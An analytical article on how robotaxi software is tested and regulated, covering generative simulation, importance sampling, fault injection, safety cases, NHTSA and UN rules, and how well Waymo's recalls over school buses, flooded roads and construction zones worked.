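Operators can test for rare conditions by editing recordings of ordinary drives. To test for an absurd speed limit, engineers could change the 35 on a recorded sign to 85 and leave everything else alone. To test for darkness at midday, they could replay a night drive with the car's clock set to one in the afternoon. If the car drove differently, its software would be using the clock in a way that could cause trouble during an eclipse. Neither test needs an elaborate simulation, but adding realistic smoke to the data from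 every camera and lidar is much harder.

### Generating scenes that no car has recorded

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates whole scenes, including smoke and fire. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so it can draw on events that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar data that matches the camera images.

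Engineers can change the car's path in a simulated scene to find out what would have happened if it had driven on instead of yielding. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. Or they can type a description, or ask for different weather or a different time of day. Waymo's examples include a drive out of a raging fire, a flooded street with furniture floating in it, and an elephant. The system can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar data, so a bystander's phone video of a burning building could probably become a test.

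Generative models improve most on older methods when the new software takes a different route from the recorded car. Waymo says that methods which only reconstruct a recorded scene break down visually if the simulated car strays too far, because they lack views from the new position. A generative model fills in the missing views with a plausible guess, but the real street might have contained something else.

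Other companies are developing similar technology. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a world model from the Chinese carmaker XPENG that runs in the car and predicts traffic before the car decides what to do. This helps with planning rather than testing. NVIDIA's Alpamayo suite includes both simulation tools and driving models.

### Does simulated smoke behave like smoke?

Waymo calls its generated scenes highly realistic, but the announcement includes no measurements of how closely they match real sensor data. The simulated sensors need to detect objects at the same distances as real ones. In smoke with a visibility of 30 metres, the lidar in the earlier example could detect a dark car only about 22 metres away. If the simulated lidar detected the same car at 35 metres, the robotaxi would have an extra 13 metres to stop, or about one second at 30 mph, so it might pass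 the simulated test and still crash in the same smoke on a real street.

The simulated smoke could also produce too many false echoes. The car would then fail tests it should pass, and engineers might make it so cautious that it stopped for steam. Waymo's announcement describes camera and lidar data but doesn't mention radar, which works better than either in thick smoke. A test without realistic radar can't show how well the car combines all three sensors.

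Engineers could measure the gap between simulation and reality by driving a car with all its sensors past real smoke and then recreating the scene in simulation. They would compare the haze in the images, the number of lidar points at each distance and, most usefully, the distance at which the software first detects each object. Webb and colleagues describe this kind of check for the car's movement, in which Waymo brakes hard on a test track and confirms that the simulated car slows down in the same way.

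Checking simulated smoke requires sensor recordings of real fires, and a company turns to simulation largely because it has few of those. Genie 3 may have learned what smoke looks like from ordinary videos, but these contain no lidar data. So the scenes that most need simulating are often the hardest to verify. Simulated darkness should be more trustworthy, since a fleet that drives at night has plenty of real recordings for comparison.

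### Searching for failures

Even a perfect simulator would waste most of its time if it reproduced ordinary driving, because almost nothing would go wrong. Testers can instead generate dangerous scenes on purpose and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If scene $x_i$ has probability $p(x_i)$ on the road and $q(x_i)$ in the test, the estimated failure rate over $N$ runs is

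$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \text{ fails}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

For example, suppose one drive in 100,000 is smoky, but the testers make half of their 1,000 runs smoky. The car crashes in 50 of the 500 smoky runs and in none of the clear ones. Each crash gets a weight of 0.00001 divided by 0.5, or 0.00002. The 50 weighted crashes add up to 0.001 over 1,000 runs, so the estimate is one crash per million drives. With ordinary random drives, the testers would have needed about three million runs for a 95 percent chance of at least one crash.

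*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) estimates which sequences of events are most likely to lead to a failure. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), a second program learns to create dangerous situations for the car. Most of the failures it found involved a pedestrian in the middle of the road when the car was close and at top speed. This failure is easy to guess, but the researchers expected less obvious ones in more complex scenes.

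The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of smoke, so if smoke is ten times as common as the testers think, crashes in smoke will be ten times as common as they estimated. The search is also limited to what the simulator can vary. A search that moves pedestrians and changes their speed won't reveal that the car drives over fire hoses if the simulator has no hoses.

### Breaking parts on purpose

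In fault injection, testers deliberately disable a component to check that the car responds safely. They might cover a camera, switch off a computer or cut the mobile connection. Webb and colleagues describe some of the responses such a test would check in a Waymo. A second computer can stop the car if the main one fails, and after a less serious fault the car should drive itself to a suitable place, such as a side street.

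They also wrote that Waymo's cars don't need a constant connection to drive safely. A tester can check this by disconnecting a car in moving traffic, at a junction and on an elevated road. If the reported explanation for the Wuhan freeze is correct, this test would probably have revealed the problem. But to find a fleet-wide effect, the operator would have to disconnect many cars at once, at least in simulation.

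Fault injection is less useful for smoke or an absurd sign because no part of the car is broken. Covering a camera is at best a rough substitute for smoke, which affects several sensors at once, by an amount that varies with distance.

### Releasing new software gradually

Operators still test on public roads after they finish their simulations. In a new area, Waymo first has people drive its cars, then lets the software drive under supervision, and finally removes the supervisor. The supervised stage is valuable for common-sense failures because a person who recognizes smoke can take over, which prevents the mistake and leaves a recording of the event.

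Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo's Safety Board can approve new software with restrictions. It can exclude conditions such as denser fog, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, and limit how many miles the fleet drives in each city. Driving fewer miles reduces the chance that an unknown flaw in the software will hurt someone.

Fewer miles also mean fewer chances to find the flaw. Suppose a new version fails once in every 10 smoky miles, and again that one mile in 100,000 is smoky. The chance of seeing even one failure is about 10 percent in a trial of 100,000 miles and 63 percent in a trial of a million. A flaw that appeared once in every 10,000 miles of ordinary driving would show up about 100 times in the longer trial. Gradual release is therefore good at finding common problems but can easily miss a serious one that occurs only in smoke.

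### Hazards that nobody has listed

The international standard ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a system's specification or performance. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to find unknown hazards before they can repair the system or restrict its use. The aim is to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. An incident can move a hazard from the unknown group to the known one. After the fire scene, heavy smoke is a known hazard for Zoox, whether or not its engineers knew about it before June.

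Operators can look for unknown hazards by analysing the design before anything goes wrong. Webb and colleagues recommend system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for dangerous interactions between parts that may all be working. Analysts list each instruction in the system and ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong or late, or lasted too long. In San Francisco, they could have foreseen the traffic jam by asking what would happen if a remote assistant's permission to cross a dark junction came late to hundreds of cars, though this is easier to notice in hindsight.

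Another way is to track how often new hazards still turn up. One of Waymo's 12 criteria for releasing software includes the rate at which it discovers new situations with a high potential for injury. Favarò and colleagues don't explain how Waymo interprets this rate, but statisticians have a simple method called the Good–Turing estimate. If a company has recorded $N$ unusual events, and $n_1$ kinds of event have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly

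$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

If a company has recorded 2,000 events and 60 kinds appeared only once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 3 percent. In another 1,000 events, the company should expect up to 30 of kinds it has never recorded, which is a good reason not to declare the list complete. The estimate covers only events the company notices.

In *Autonomous cars need common sense*, Igal Raichelgauz proposes measuring common sense during ordinary driving instead of waiting for rare failures. He suggests checking whether a car anticipates that a child near the kerb may run out, or that a parked truck may hide a pedestrian. Raichelgauz runs Autobrains, which supplies driving technology, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. It is still attractive because children near kerbs are far more common than fires. However, a car could pass by slowing down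 for everything. A fairer test would use pairs of scenes, such as a child beside the road and a child behind a high fence, and require the car to slow down only for the first. Someone would still have to show that cars with better scores also do better in smoke, which they might not.

### Putting the evidence together

None of these methods is sufficient alone, so developers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes Waymo's approach, whose overall aim is the "absence of unreasonable risk".

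A safety case for smoke might start with the claim that the car stays out of active fire scenes. To support it, the developer would have to show that the car detects smoke early enough, can stop before reaching it, and doesn't mistake it for steam. Each point needs its own evidence from tracks, simulations or roads. Writing all this down lets somebody else look for gaps. A reviewer might ask whether anyone had compared the simulated smoke with smoke from a real fire.

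Waymo has published its criteria but not the scores its software must achieve. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. They also say that nobody can yet add up all the risks into one number, so Waymo's managers use judgement to combine the results. A single failed criterion doesn't automatically block a release, although individual events have stopped or restricted releases in the past. This is a reasonable way to handle evidence that doesn't fit on one scale, but it also means that outsiders can't tell how well a car had to perform in fog or smoke before Waymo approved it. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) concedes that companies have no agreed method for making the approval decision.

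### What regulators plan to require

On 10 March 2026, NHTSA began work on its own minimum performance standards for automated driving. It expects the work to lead to one or more federal safety standards, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By law, such standards must be practicable, meet a safety need and be stated in objective terms. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, plans to begin by identifying "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026). Fischer adds that a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of the engineering society SAE will support the work.

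Morrison told Bloomberg News that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. That certainty is fair to the manufacturer, but it makes the test predictable. If the standard specifies one fire engine, one kind of smoke and one street, a company can train its software for exactly that scene, and the car could pass without being any better at handling other fires.

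NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing the range of possible tests but choosing the details of each test at random. The rules might allow any smoke density between two limits, several types of emergency vehicle and any position on the road. A manufacturer could still test the whole range in advance, though it would lose some of the certainty Morrison promised. The standard would still cover only hazards that somebody had thought to include.

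The United Nations has adopted rules that pay more attention to how a company looks for hazards. On 24 June 2026 the United States, China, Japan and Europe voted for a global technical regulation on automated driving, and a matching UN regulation passed the same day. The draft that NHTSA sought comments on in January required a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after deployment, and covered the manufacturer's test methods. This approach can address hazards that no fixed test includes, but it depends on the assessor's ability to find the weak points in a long technical argument. NHTSA asked the public how the draft might relate to future American rules, so the two approaches may be combined.

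A bill before Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would set more specific requirements for emergencies. Operators would have to answer an emergency line within 30 seconds; one San Francisco call had lasted 53 minutes. Authorities could order robotaxis to stay out of an area for up to 72 hours, and operators would have two minutes to comply. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the cars behave around emergency crews. These rules would be comparatively easy to test, because an inspector can call the line or declare a practice exclusion zone without waiting for a fire.

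NHTSA has some power over cars without manual controls because they need an exemption from its safety standards. Under its new approach, it can start with narrow operating conditions and widen them as the system improves, much as Waymo's Safety Board does within the company. On 30 July, about three weeks after Zoox filed its smoke recall, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years on these terms. NHTSA could also require Zoox to report every encounter with heavy smoke, including those its cars handled well, which would provide the total number of encounters missing from the recall report.

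## What happens after a failure on the road, and do the repairs hold?

When a robotaxi's software detects that it may not be able to handle a scene, the car usually slows down. It can then request remote assistance. If it gets no useful answer, it looks for a place to pull over. If it finds none, it stops in its lane.

Stopping leaves the car in a stable state but can delay or endanger other people. Suppose a robotaxi blocks its lane for five minutes on a street with one lane in each direction, and 1,200 vehicles an hour use that lane. The 100 vehicles that line up behind it, at about 25 feet each, form a queue nearly half a mile long, which can hold up a fire engine several junctions away. On a freeway or in smoke, the drivers behind may hit the stopped car. If a fire engine comes up behind, most human drivers would edge through a red light or onto the kerb to make room, but a robotaxi may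 wait for permission to move. First responders have had to move some of Waymo's cars manually, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026).

Engineers can't solve this by making the car keep moving whenever it might be in the way. Waymo's software already had such a feature for buses, and in autumn 2025 it led cars to drive past school buses that had stopped for children.

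### When the remote assistant is wrong

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop signs extended, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop signs still out. This account comes from a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

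The car had stopped and signaled for help, as it should in an unclear situation, and a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. The day was clear and dry, so bad weather doesn't explain the mistake. The assistant may have had a poor picture or pressed the wrong button. Four other vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo waited, which may have made it look as if the bus wasn't loading. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

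The software doesn't have to treat an assistant's answer as final. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it calculates a 95 percent chance that the signals are active, and that assistants answer this question correctly 99.5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent of the car's, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.005}{0.95 \times 0.005 + 0.05 \times 0.995} \approx 0.09$$

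A 9 percent chance that children are crossing is far too high for the car to proceed when waiting would take perhaps half a minute. The car could wait until its own cameras detect that the arms have folded in, or until a second assistant agrees.

Rare mistakes also add up across a fleet. If Waymo's cars met 2,000 stopped school buses a week and asked for help with one in ten, assistants with the same accuracy would wrongly send one car past a bus every week.

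An answer can also go out of date. If an assistant takes ten seconds to reply and the bus driver switches on the signals after three, a "No" based on the earlier picture may be wrong by the time it reaches the car. A driver at the scene remembers the last few minutes, while an assistant who handles many cars has to work out each new scene from scratch. More staff would shorten queues like the one during the San Francisco power cut, but they wouldn't give an assistant a better view, and the depth of a flood is hard to judge from another state using a picture of its surface.

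### What a recall requires

An operator's fastest response to a failure is to keep its cars away from the hazard. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep, and drove on at reduced speed. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather rules and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. An operator can also suspend a whole service, as Waymo did with freeway trips in May. New software usually takes longer because engineers have to find the cause and test the change.

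A recall adds legal duties to these measures. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report to NHTSA what is wrong, how many vehicles may have the defect, how it learned of the problem and what the remedy is. Waymo had no final remedy when it recalled its cars over flooded roads, and NHTSA (2026) told it to file an amended report. Manufacturers normally have to notify owners too, but Waymo owns all its cars.

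A recalled robotaxi can receive new software without returning to a workshop or leaving service. Waymo had updated every car by 17 November 2025, before its Safety Board decided on the school-bus recall on 2 December. Its 2026 suspension lasted 37 days, from 19 May to 25 June, but it applied only to freeways, and the company had imposed it before deciding on a recall.

None of Waymo's three reports includes test results for the repairs, so outsiders have to judge whether they worked from what happened afterwards.

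| Recall | Cars | Reported before the remedy | Remedy on all cars | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | More cars passed buses in Austin, including on 12 January and 25 March 2026 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | One car, 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 (restrictions only) | Service pauses in Georgia and Texas in May and San Francisco in November |
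| Construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries, 11 April to 18 May 2026 | 29 June 2026 | Three cars on US 101, 5 November 2026 |

### School buses

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the original defect to a software release that reached most of its fleet in mid-September 2025. The cars had long had features to keep them from obstructing buses, but the release changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. A human driver would understand that a bus with its stop arm out is not waiting for other vehicles to move.

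NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after an incident in Georgia. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA (2025) reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed new software between 5 and 17 November. With the update, the cars prioritize staying still for a loading bus over keeping out of the way.

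Waymo said the change made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Officials in Austin had asked it to stay off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but it declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district counted five violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports. Some of these may involve cars that had not yet received the update, so they are weak evidence that the repair failed. The January case is much stronger evidence. The NTSB has since added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

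On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet. The update may still have reduced how often each car passed school buses. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, whereas almost a year had passed since, so the later period could include more incidents even at a lower rate.

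Waymo also told The Straits Times that it had received no citations since March. Its safety chief had said in January that its cars met thousands of school buses a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If we assume 2,000 a week, the 12 citations in seven weeks of autumn 2025 amount to about one per 1,200 encounters. By the rule of three, it would take about 36,000 encounters without a citation, or 18 weeks of school, to show that the rate has fallen at least tenfold. Roughly 20 weeks of school passed between late March and the NHTSA query.

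Waymo's cars may now be much better around school buses, provided that police and bus cameras still catch the same share of violations. But one update does not seem to have been enough. The November software changed how the car weighed staying still against getting out of the way, so it could not have corrected a remote assistant who wrongly said the signals were off.

### Construction zones

In Phoenix, one Waymo on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone,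 or both.

The first repair may have been little help with the second problem. A list of planned closures can keep a car off a closed ramp, but it doesn't determine how the planner should weigh a row of cones against, say, a lorry merging from the other side.

Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May. He said it sped up among the construction signs while police chased it. It eventually left the highway and entered a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. This is only one passenger's account, but it fits the defect Waymo reported, which includes driving through such zones at speed.

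In the version of the recall report that NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised better performance but gave little detail. In the 2 July revision, Waymo explained that the new software recognizes construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help in these zones.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars running a traffic break, in which officers hold back all the lanes behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions"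 into active construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips elsewhere too. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The June repair didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have made it less common. The cars entered construction zones in groups, so days with an incident are a better measure than the number of cars. There were three such days in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. At that rate, we would expect ten or eleven more during the 133 days of freeway service from 25 June to 5 November. If 5 November was the only one, the repair helped a great deal, because the chance of so few at the earlier rate is only about 1 in 3,000.

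However, this comparison starts on the day of the first incident, which exaggerates the earlier rate. Waymo began freeway service in California in November 2025, roughly 180 days before the May incidents. At a rate of three incident days in 180, we would expect about two in the next 133, and would see one or none about 35 percent of the time by chance alone. One incident day is therefore no evidence of improvement. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many construction zones its cars passed before and after the repair.

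### Flooded roads

The restrictions of 20 April reduced how often cars would meet deep water on fast roads, but did not change how they would respond to it. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. Floods also led to the November suspension in San Francisco. The flooded streets may have been slower ones, which the April restrictions did not target.

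A restriction like this also depends on the forecast. A burst water main can flood a street on a dry day, and a blocked drain can flood one street but not the next. The car itself needs to stop before water it can't cross, without stopping for every puddle. Waymo was still working on the final remedy when it filed the recall.

### Repairing the scene or the class

An engineer can repair how the car handles the exact scene in an incident report, such as a closed ramp in Phoenix, or repair the whole class of failures, such as entering any road that workers have closed. Repairing the class is much harder, partly because it can have several causes. A car might enter a closed road because it misses a sign, gives the cones too little weight or follows bad advice from an assistant.

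Repairs can be narrow. Part of the June update improved the response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". But police can run a traffic break anywhere on a freeway, and the car on I-280 failed to respond properly to one. If that car had not detected a construction zone, this part of the update would not have applied.

The class of failure can also be broader than buses or roadworks. Waymo's software gave too much priority to keeping out of the way in the school-bus recall, and to avoiding other freeway hazards in the construction recall. In both, a reasonable goal outweighed a more important one. The similarity may be superficial, since Waymo's descriptions are short and different parts of the software could be at fault. But if both failures came from one weakness in how the planner weighs its goals, adding a separate rule for each kind of scene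 would leave that weakness in place, and the cars might fail again in other scenes, such as a funeral procession or a level crossing.

An independent tester could find out how widely a repair works by keeping some test scenes secret. Suppose the old software fails in 40 of 200 simulated construction zones with different cones, signs and lighting. The tester gives the engineers 100 of these scenes and keeps the other 100, with 20 of the failures in each set. If the new software fails in one of the engineers' scenes but 15 of the secret ones, the engineers have mostly repaired just the scenes they had. If it fails in one of the engineers' scenes and two of the secret ones, the repair probably works for construction zones in general, or at least for the kinds the tester thought to include. The test should also contain harmless scenes, such as cones stacked on a parked truck, to catch overcautious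 software.

Evidence from the road is more convincing where encounters are common. With thousands of school bus encounters a week, a large improvement shows up within one school year. Fire scenes are much rarer, so regulators will have to rely more on hidden tests and a clear explanation of what went wrong when they assess repairs for smoke.

### Is fast correction an advantage?

Waymo decided on the school-bus update on 30 October 2025, and 18 days later all 3,067 cars had it. No one can correct human drivers that quickly. Austin's school district has recorded thousands of illegal passes in a school year, most of them by people, according to School Bus Fleet. These counts don't show that Waymo's cars are safer around buses, because Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis.

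The overall record also supports the operators. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year, but it also put more cars on the road.

However, fast updates can spread errors as well as repairs. A software update made Waymos drive past school buses. It reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Phil Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the problem, and the later incidents support his view.

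A broader criticism is that the public encounters each new class of failure before the engineers do. Children in Austin and road workers in California took part in discovering these defects without agreeing to it. Nobody was hurt in the school-bus incidents covered by the recall or when cars entered construction zones on US 101, but a car driving at speed past people at work could easily kill someone.

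This is a good reason to restrict robotaxis while a repair remains unproven, but not to ban them, since human drivers also make mistakes around strangers who never agreed to the risk. The January incident happened at about 7:55 a.m., according to the NTSB. It would not have happened if Waymo had kept its cars off the road during pickup hours, as the school district asked, whatever the reason for the assistant's answer. Such a restriction prevents every failure of this kind during those hours, though the company loses some trips. California has now taken this approach on freeways, where its ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections.

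### What followed NHTSA's demand

NHTSA's July letter included no specific penalties for developers who failed to propose solutions by the end of the month, according to dpa-AFX. Neither the agency nor the companies appear to have published the proposals, so outsiders can't check whether the developers promised fixes for particular scenes or for the whole class of such scenes.

Fischer reports that on 30 July NHTSA asked for public comments on new guidance that would cover emergency responders and remote assistance. The same day, the agency granted Zoox its exemption. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that Zoox still needs permission from each state before it can launch its service. In September the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) sent NHTSA its recommendations, which it announced in *A national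 AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

Waymo has since made at least one repair in the area the letter covers. On 19 November it filed a recall over how its cars respond to police and other emergency workers directing traffic at intersections. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions, then collided with something after the officer was briefly hidden from view. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, the same day one of them tried to pass the police on I-280.

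The company filed a second recall on 19 November, for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The next day, it said it was still working on the remedy.
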